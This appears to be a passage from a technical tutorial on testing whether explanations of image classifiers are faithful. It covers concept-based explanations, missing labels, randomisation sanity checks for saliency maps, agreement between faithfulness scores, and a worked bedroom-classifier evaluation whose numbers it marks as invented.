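Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower if those objects are harder to recognise than the bathroom. They trained linear classifiers to predict each concept from the features of a network trained on ImageNet, and scored them by normalised average precision. To calculate average precision, they ranked the images by score, found the share of images containing the concept from the top of the ranking down to each such image, and averaged these shares. Normalising for base rates makes the scores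 of rare and common concepts comparable.

The median prediction score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scenes in Places365. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species. Interpretable Basis Decomposition identified the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes, and every scene had at least one that was harder to predict than the scene itself. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and all five of their concepts scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. Some scenes also had concepts that were easier to predict, such as pastures, which scored 19.2% while cows scored 63.7%.

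They conclude that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation based on it to be correct. That goes too far, because a network can use evidence that it detects unreliably. If it has nine independent cues that are each right 70% of the time about whether a room is a bathroom, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time. One cue might be a partial toilet detector that works only when the seat is visible. It would detect toilets poorly in general, but the network would still be using toilets as evidence.

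The comparison also favours the scenes because the scene classifier learned from 1.8 million images, while some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. For CUB, some of the gap may come from errors in the concept labels, since even a perfect detector would score badly against wrong labels.

The argument is still a good reason for caution. If a network's features barely distinguish images with screen doors from images without them, an explanation that lists "screen door" probably refers to something else in bathrooms. A deletion test could settle the matter for toilets. The evaluator would remove the toilet from photographs in which the linear classifier misses it, then check whether the "bathroom" score falls more than when a control region of the same size is removed.

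### How many concepts people can use

The regressions can use dozens of concepts at a time. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 online workers. Three groups marked which of the listed concepts they could see in a photograph, then guessed which of four scenes the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

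| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The study used only images for which the explanation and the classifier agreed, so anyone who had recognised every concept correctly would have got every answer right. The concepts were therefore only slightly more useful than example images, and took longer to use.

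When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each explanation matched the classifier, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit is based on people's preferences, since nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and developers looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The limit applies to the concepts shown to a reader. If an evaluator shortens the vocabulary before fitting the explanation, concepts that the classifier uses may be removed.

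### Missing labels

Monfort and colleagues measured how much missing labels can distort a test. They ran 8,761 videos through a network trained on Moments in Time. When each video had only its original label, the network's top answer counted as correct 23.0% of the time. When they added the other actions that workers had confirmed, the figure rose to 40.0%. At least 22% of the answers first counted as errors were therefore correct.

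How Monfort and colleagues chose which actions to check may have raised the network's measured accuracy. In one method, they ran an earlier network, also trained on Moments in Time, and asked workers to check its top answer. Two networks trained on the same data probably make similar predictions, so the actions that the tested network predicted were more likely to get a label than other missing actions. The added labels are still correct, because workers confirmed them. The true accuracy could be higher than 40.0%, because some actions remain unlabelled.

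In one example, a person snaps their fingers and then laughs, but the only label is "snapping". If a classifier predicts "laughing" and a saliency map highlights the mouth, both are right. An evaluator who used only this label would count the prediction as an error, and might conclude from the map that the classifier confuses laughing with snapping because it relies on the face.

Missing labels can also make a deletion test misleading. Suppose a photograph shows two beds and the annotator outlined only one. When the evaluator removes the outlined bed, the other bed keeps the "bedroom" score high. The score falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the classifier doesn't use beds.

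### Concepts outside the vocabulary

If the classifier uses something that nobody labelled, an explanation limited to the labels can't name it. It will usually name something that appears alongside it instead. In this invented example, a classifier predicts "bedroom" whenever it detects curtains and ignores everything else. The dataset has 100 photographs:

| | With a bed | Without a bed |
|---|---|---|
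| Curtains | 45 photographs, all predicted "bedroom" | 5 photographs, all predicted "bedroom" |
| No curtains | 5 photographs, none predicted "bedroom" | 45 photographs, none predicted "bedroom" |

A classifier whose predictions depend only on curtains might still predict "bedroom" for 90% of photographs with a bed and 10% of those without. If the annotators labelled only beds, an unpenalised logistic regression would give "bed" a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9), or about 4.4, which makes beds look very important. If they also labelled curtains, it would become clear that beds make no difference to the prediction.

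A second dataset can reveal the problem even if it has no labels for curtains. If beds appear in half of its photographs with curtains and half of those without, the weight of "bed" falls to zero. But if beds and curtains are correlated in the second dataset as well, the weight stays high and both datasets give the same wrong answer.

Gaps like this are common, as with the actions missing from Broden and the unlabelled ship's mast that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found.

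### Why random concepts can work

A bottleneck model can be accurate even if its concepts do not mean what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), replaces the learned concepts with random directions in a trained network's activation space. The final classifier's accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the original network. Models with learned concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

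The reason is that the final classifier can undo the conversion. Suppose a layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and a class score is x₁ + x₂. Two meaningless concepts are

c₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and c₂ = x₁ − x₂

The final classifier can recover the original score exactly by computing (2c₁ − c₂)/3. A real layer may have hundreds or thousands of activations, but they tend to vary in far fewer independent ways. If they lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts are almost always enough to recover them. If they lie on a curved surface, the number of concepts needed depends mainly on the surface's dimension and only weakly on the size of the layer.

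Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore test the concept values directly. They call a conversion faithful if its errors against the true concept labels are as small as possible on the images the model has to classify. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness because it leaves out whether the final classifier uses the concepts as described.

The main test uses Elements, a set of artificial images in which the shape, colour and texture of each object are known. It compares the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class when given the correct concepts. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

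| Labels used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy of fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

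The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy revealed none of the problems. Concept accuracy can also be misleading. With labels from Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase, the concepts were 85% accurate but almost useless to the fixed rule. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these images, and when each concept is uncommon, a model that nearly always predicts "absent" is right most of the time.

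### Measuring the gap between datasets

To estimate how badly a concept learned on one dataset will transfer to another, Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from earlier theory:

error on the task ≤ error on the labelled dataset + d/2 + Ω + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the smallest combined error a single concept detector could achieve on both datasets. They treat λ as negligible because they assume the concept means the same thing in both.

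The evaluator can estimate d without any concept labels for the task. A simple classifier, called a discriminator, learns to tell from the network's activations which dataset an image came from. If it is wrong a fraction ε of the time,

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the discriminator can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is right 90% of the time, d is 1.6, so the bound allows the error to increase by 0.8. That guarantees almost nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

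It works better as a way to rank datasets. On Elements, the correlation between d and the actual difference in error was above 0.9. With CUB and Broden it was above 0.85, but there were only four pairings, two of which paired a dataset with itself. The researchers also had to match concepts by hand, for instance by treating "upperparts" in CUB as "body" in Broden. These concepts differ slightly, so λ may not be negligible, and the discriminator can't detect a difference in meaning.

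### Labels written by machines

Another way to avoid the gap is to have a vision-language model label the task's own images. Such a model takes images and text as input, so it can classify whether an image matches a phrase such as "striped wing". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with human ones on three datasets: Shapes3d (computer-generated coloured objects), CelebA and CUB. Each cell gives precision (the share of the model's labels that matched the human ones) followed by recall (the share of human labels that the model reproduced), both averaged across concepts.

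| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO labelled birds very well but coloured shapes poorly, though the shapes seem much easier. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike its training data. The models tested are small and fairly old, and current ones would probably do better, but good labels on one dataset don't guarantee good labels on another.

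The kind of labelling error matters as well as the number of errors. In the Elements test, 25% random errors did little harm because they mostly averaged out. A labelling model that marks a boat in every image that contains water repeats the same mistake, so the concept learned from its labels will partly represent water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the size of the labelling errors for each concept and their correlation with the network's activations. Both measurements require true labels for at least a sample of images.

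The average correlation differed very little between the labelling models, at 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, but the fixed rule gave the reverse ranking, with DINOv3 reaching 78% and Grounding DINO only 4%. The correlation helps show that errors are systematic, but it is a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

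A small number of human labels can help a great deal. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, collected human labels for 340 images per dataset, between 0.7% and 7% of the training images. They then predicted the concepts in other images from those with similar features in CLIP. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Dataset | Best model with only machine labels | With 340 human-labelled images |
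|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The method also selects which concepts people label, starting with the most uncertain. Most of the benefit may come from the human labels themselves, since an ordinary linear classifier did about as well on CelebA and skin lesions when both used DINOv3 features.

### Choosing a dataset

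The best probe images are usually similar to those the classifier was trained on or will be used on. An evaluator can compare candidate datasets with the discriminator before paying for labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest also testing whether the network's last layer, retrained on the probe images, can reproduce the network's original predictions. It reproduced 63.7% of predictions with Pascal, 75.7% with ADE20K and 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on CUB. These figures measure how much a new layer can learn from the probe images. Ramaswamy and colleagues call them upper bounds on how much of the model a dataset can explain, which is too strict because the original last layer reproduces every prediction from the same features. The results also depend on the number of probe images, so the evaluator should compare samples of equal size.

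The vocabulary should include less obvious concepts that the classifier might plausibly use. For a bedroom classifier, that means curtains, lamps and wall colours as well as beds. To find missing concepts, the evaluator can examine the photographs for which the explanation is worst at reproducing the classifier's predictions and look for what they have in common.

The evaluator should also audit the labels, especially for missing ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have the label "lamp". The evaluator checks 300 of the images without the label and finds lamps in nine, or 3%. At that rate, about 297 of the 9,900 images without the label contain lamps, three times as many as have the label. The evaluator should also check whether annotators missed lamps more often in images that the classifier calls bedrooms, since those errors would not average out.

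The last step is to repeat the analysis on a second dataset and on two halves of the first. If the two halves give different results, there is too little data. If their results are similar but the second dataset's differ, the evaluator should resample the images so that the concepts have the same base rates in both datasets, and see whether the difference remains. The evaluator can then directly test concepts that appear in only one of the explanations. For example, to find out whether the classifier associates dogs with corn fields, the evaluator can add dogs to photographs of corn fields and measure the change in the score.

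## Checking the measure and reporting the verdict

An unfaithful explanation can score well even on a well-chosen dataset. Evaluators can check for this by making a change that should alter the explanation or its score and seeing whether it does.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency methods. If a method's maps depend on what a network has learned, they should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layer, computed a new map and compared it with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued in this way until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged.

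In networks trained on ImageNet and two sets of small pictures, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomised. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps stayed similar if the comparison ignored whether each pixel's score was positive or negative, but if the signs were kept, the similarity vanished almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation because the method multiplies its gradients by the picture itself.

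The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although this network had learned nothing general about digits. Maps from some methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all, so judging maps by eye is unreliable.

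Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails their test is unsuitable for finding faults in a network, because it would produce much the same map for a network that had learned nothing.

### How much the test can rule out

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test can conflict with deletion tests. They replaced the 30 most salient patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this deletion test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although both had done better than it in the randomisation test.

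They give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that noisy maps have an advantage. The usual index of visual similarity includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get a very low similarity, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass.

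The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper weights are. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem for a single neuron implies that if one group of inputs is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation.

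They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps, not to rank the methods that pass. But their deletion result doesn't establish that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. Blurring has its own side effects, and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal in ROAR and kept showing the outline of a dog that was unimportant to the classification in BAM.

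The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that if a picture contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object. They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one, so it passed the check. The evidence is a set of example maps without measurements, but it shows that a method that fails the check on one task may pass it on another.

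Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs to the randomisation test. One averages out noise by sampling, and the other replaces the similarity index with the increase in a map's complexity after full randomisation. Passing even a repaired test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change with the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network uses.

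### Do saliency scores agree?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the scores used to evaluate explanations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. Two of the three scores are deletion tests, one starting with the most salient pixels and the other with the least salient. The third removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency with the resulting change in output.

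They measured whether each score ranked the methods the same way from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between images and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so a value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had raised agreement by regularly ranking last. The correlation-based score never exceeded 0.18.

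The scores also disagreed. SHAP and gradient-times-input ranked highest when the most salient pixels were removed first, but removing the least salient first reversed the order and placed the edge detector among the best. An edge detector gives low saliency to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Its high rank is strong evidence against the least-salient-first score, because an edge detector doesn't use the network and so cannot explain it.

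Low agreement between images is harder to interpret, because the best method may differ from one image to another. If it does, even a perfect measure would have a low alpha. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and very small images, and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found better agreement using another kind of score, which is much like the grid pointing game except that two of the four photographs come from the class to be explained. For a ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 when the grids contained only cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for 10,000 grids drawn from all ImageNet classes. For a smaller network, VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

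When Fresz and colleagues added scores that also count negative saliency, the ranking of methods usually changed from one score to another. They also note that a map highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly. A consistent score can therefore still fail to identify a useless explanation.

### MetaQuantus

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing explanation scores without knowing the correct explanation. The evaluator first changes the image or the network's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same. The score and its ranking of methods should also stay the same. The evaluator then makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, and the score should get worse. MetaQuantus averages the results into a number from 0 to 1.

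The table shows four of the ten scores tested on ImageNet. In the last two columns, the first figure is for changes to the image and the second is for changes to the weights.

| Score | Overall | Ranking unchanged after small changes | Score worse after large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion test) | 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
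| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.20 / 0.03 |
| Share of saliency inside the object | 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.36 |

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and compares their total saliency with the drop in output. Its ranking results in the ImageNet test, 0.34 and 0.33, are no better than chance, because the test compared three explanation methods and randomly shuffling three methods leaves each in its original place a third of the time.

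The pointing game has the opposite problem. Its ranking is very stable, but it hardly responds when the network is badly damaged. Hedström and colleagues suggest this is because almost any map can hit a large object mask. Part of the reason may also be that the pointing game records only hits and misses, so a map that already missed can't score worse.

The requirement that scores get worse is also debatable, because after a large change to the weights, the method may explain the damaged network faithfully. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable score isn't necessarily valid.

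Faithfulness scores still disagree in recent work. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, one score correlated with several others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two more had no correlation with the rest.

### Different properties or unreliable scores?

Two scores can disagree because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight scores in a common form that separates three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some scores test whether the output depends on the highlighted content, some whether that content alone is enough to produce the output, and others whether the saliency values predict how much the output changes when the input is altered.

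In the earlier example of a bedroom with a bed and pillows, the classifier didn't depend on the bed, but the bed alone was nearly enough to produce the classification. A test of dependence would therefore reject the explanation "because of the bed", while a test of sufficiency would accept it, and both results would be correct.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most differences between the eight scores are of this kind, and that evaluators should choose a score based on what readers will take the explanation to mean. Their argument is convincing for the formulas. But because they compare exact definitions, without sampling noise or badly filled gaps, their analysis can't show how much of the disagreement in an actual experiment comes from error.

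An evaluator can estimate this by running each score twice, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. If r is the correlation between two scores, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each score with its own repeat, a standard correction from psychological testing estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

r / √(r₁r₂)

Suppose two scores correlate at 0.30. If each correlates at only 0.40 with its own repeat, correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation between them to 0.75, so they probably measure much the same thing, but unreliably. If each correlates at 0.95 with its repeat, the corrected value is 0.32, and they mostly measure different things. The correction assumes that the two scores have unrelated errors, which isn't true of two deletion tests that both fill gaps with grey.

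Repeating a score can't reveal an error that occurs every time. To find such an error, the evaluator needs explanations of known quality, such as an edge detector, the random concepts used to check SURF, the altered labels used to check scores for unit names, or maps of a network with a planted feature. If two stable scores both rate these explanations correctly but disagree about a new one, they are probably measuring different properties.

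Faithfulness is also different from usefulness. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three faithfulness scores with the practical usefulness of saliency methods and found that all three predicted usefulness poorly.

### A complete evaluation

Suppose a developer says, "This scene classifier recognises bedrooms by the bed." All the numbers in this example are invented.

The sentence is too vague for any result to disprove, so the evaluator replaces it with a claim about how much the classifier depends on the bed. The new claim is that when the classifier labels a photograph "bedroom" and a bed is visible, removing the bed lowers the "bedroom" probability by at least 0.10 more than removing other content of the same shape and size. The evaluator chooses the 0.10 threshold before looking at any results.

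ADE20K has 400 suitable photographs, in each of which the classifier predicts "bedroom" and an outlined bed fills 5% to 30% of the picture. Larger beds would leave no room for a control region of the same size. The evaluator also checks each photograph for a second bed that the annotator missed.

The first test removes the bed and fills the gap with a generated background. The equal-area control is the same as in the earlier deletion example, with 20 bed-shaped regions per photograph, none overlapping the bed. For a random control, the evaluator removes a randomly chosen labelled object and compares the effect with that of removing regions of the same size. If removing random objects also had a much larger effect than removing their equal-area controls, the test would be detecting objects in general.

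The second test adds a bed to living rooms and offices that have none. Its control adds a sofa or wardrobe of the same size in the same place. This test doesn't need a generated background, and the pillows and curtains of a real bedroom can't hide the bed's effect. But it assumes that the classifier responds to a bed in an office the same way as to a bed in a bedroom. It also tests a different claim, that a bed counts as evidence for "bedroom". The evaluator again requires a difference of 0.10.

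For each photograph, the evaluator subtracts the control's effect from the bed's effect. If these differences have mean m and standard deviation s over n photographs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

m ± 1.96 s/√n

For removal on ADE20K, m is 0.05, s is 0.30 and n is 400, so the interval is 0.05 ± 0.03. The 20 control regions in one photograph count as a single observation because they come from the same picture. For small or very uneven samples, the evaluator can instead resample the photographs with replacement 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages. Neither interval accounts for errors caused by the filling, so the evaluator repeats the removal with a blurred filling, which gives a similar result.

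The evaluator then runs both tests on Pascal, where 100 photographs qualify for removal:

| Test | Photographs | Effect of bed or object | Effect of control | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove bed, ADE20K | 400 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Remove random object, ADE20K | 400 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Remove bed, Pascal | 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |
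| Add bed, ADE20K | 400 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 (0.26 to 0.34) |
| Add bed, Pascal | 100 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) |

The claim passes on Pascal but fails on ADE20K, where the whole interval is below 0.10. Adding a bed has a large effect on both datasets. Averaging the four bed results would produce a pass and hide the most informative part of the evaluation.

The split may be due to redundancy: pillows and lamps may be enough for the classifier when the bed is missing from ADE20K's photographs of whole rooms, but less often in Pascal's closer views. Another possible reason is that the image generator filled the gap with a new bed or something like one. The evaluator checks 50 of the edited ADE20K photographs and finds a new bed in one, which is too few to explain the result.

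The evaluator tests for redundancy on 200 ADE20K photographs not used in the first round, because the idea came from the earlier results. The effects, after subtracting equal-area controls, are 0.05 for removing the bed alone and 0.04 for removing the pillows alone. Removing both has an effect of 0.32, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.37, so either one can largely replace the other.

The developer's sentence is therefore wrong as a general description. The classifier uses beds as evidence, but in photographs of whole rooms it seldom needs them if pillows are visible. The pasted beds had pillows on them, so the evaluator would have to repeat the addition test with bare beds before saying how much of the 0.30 comes from the bed itself.

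### What to report

Small choices can change a result like this one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists among these choices the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) states such choices precisely. It replaces removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, computes one score from 100 random sets of about 5% of the input values, and leaves images without masks out of its localisation scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several scores and reporting where they disagree.

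A report on an evaluation should state at least:

- the model and its training data, the class and output measured, and the layer if the test looks inside the network
- the dataset, how the evaluator chose the images, how many were left out, and roughly how many labels are missing
- what the evaluator removed, what filled the gap, and whether another filling changed the result
- each control and its own result, as well as the difference
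- the number of images, the confidence interval, and the sources of error that the interval leaves out
- the exact claim that the tests support, including the kind of image it applies to, and any test that went against it
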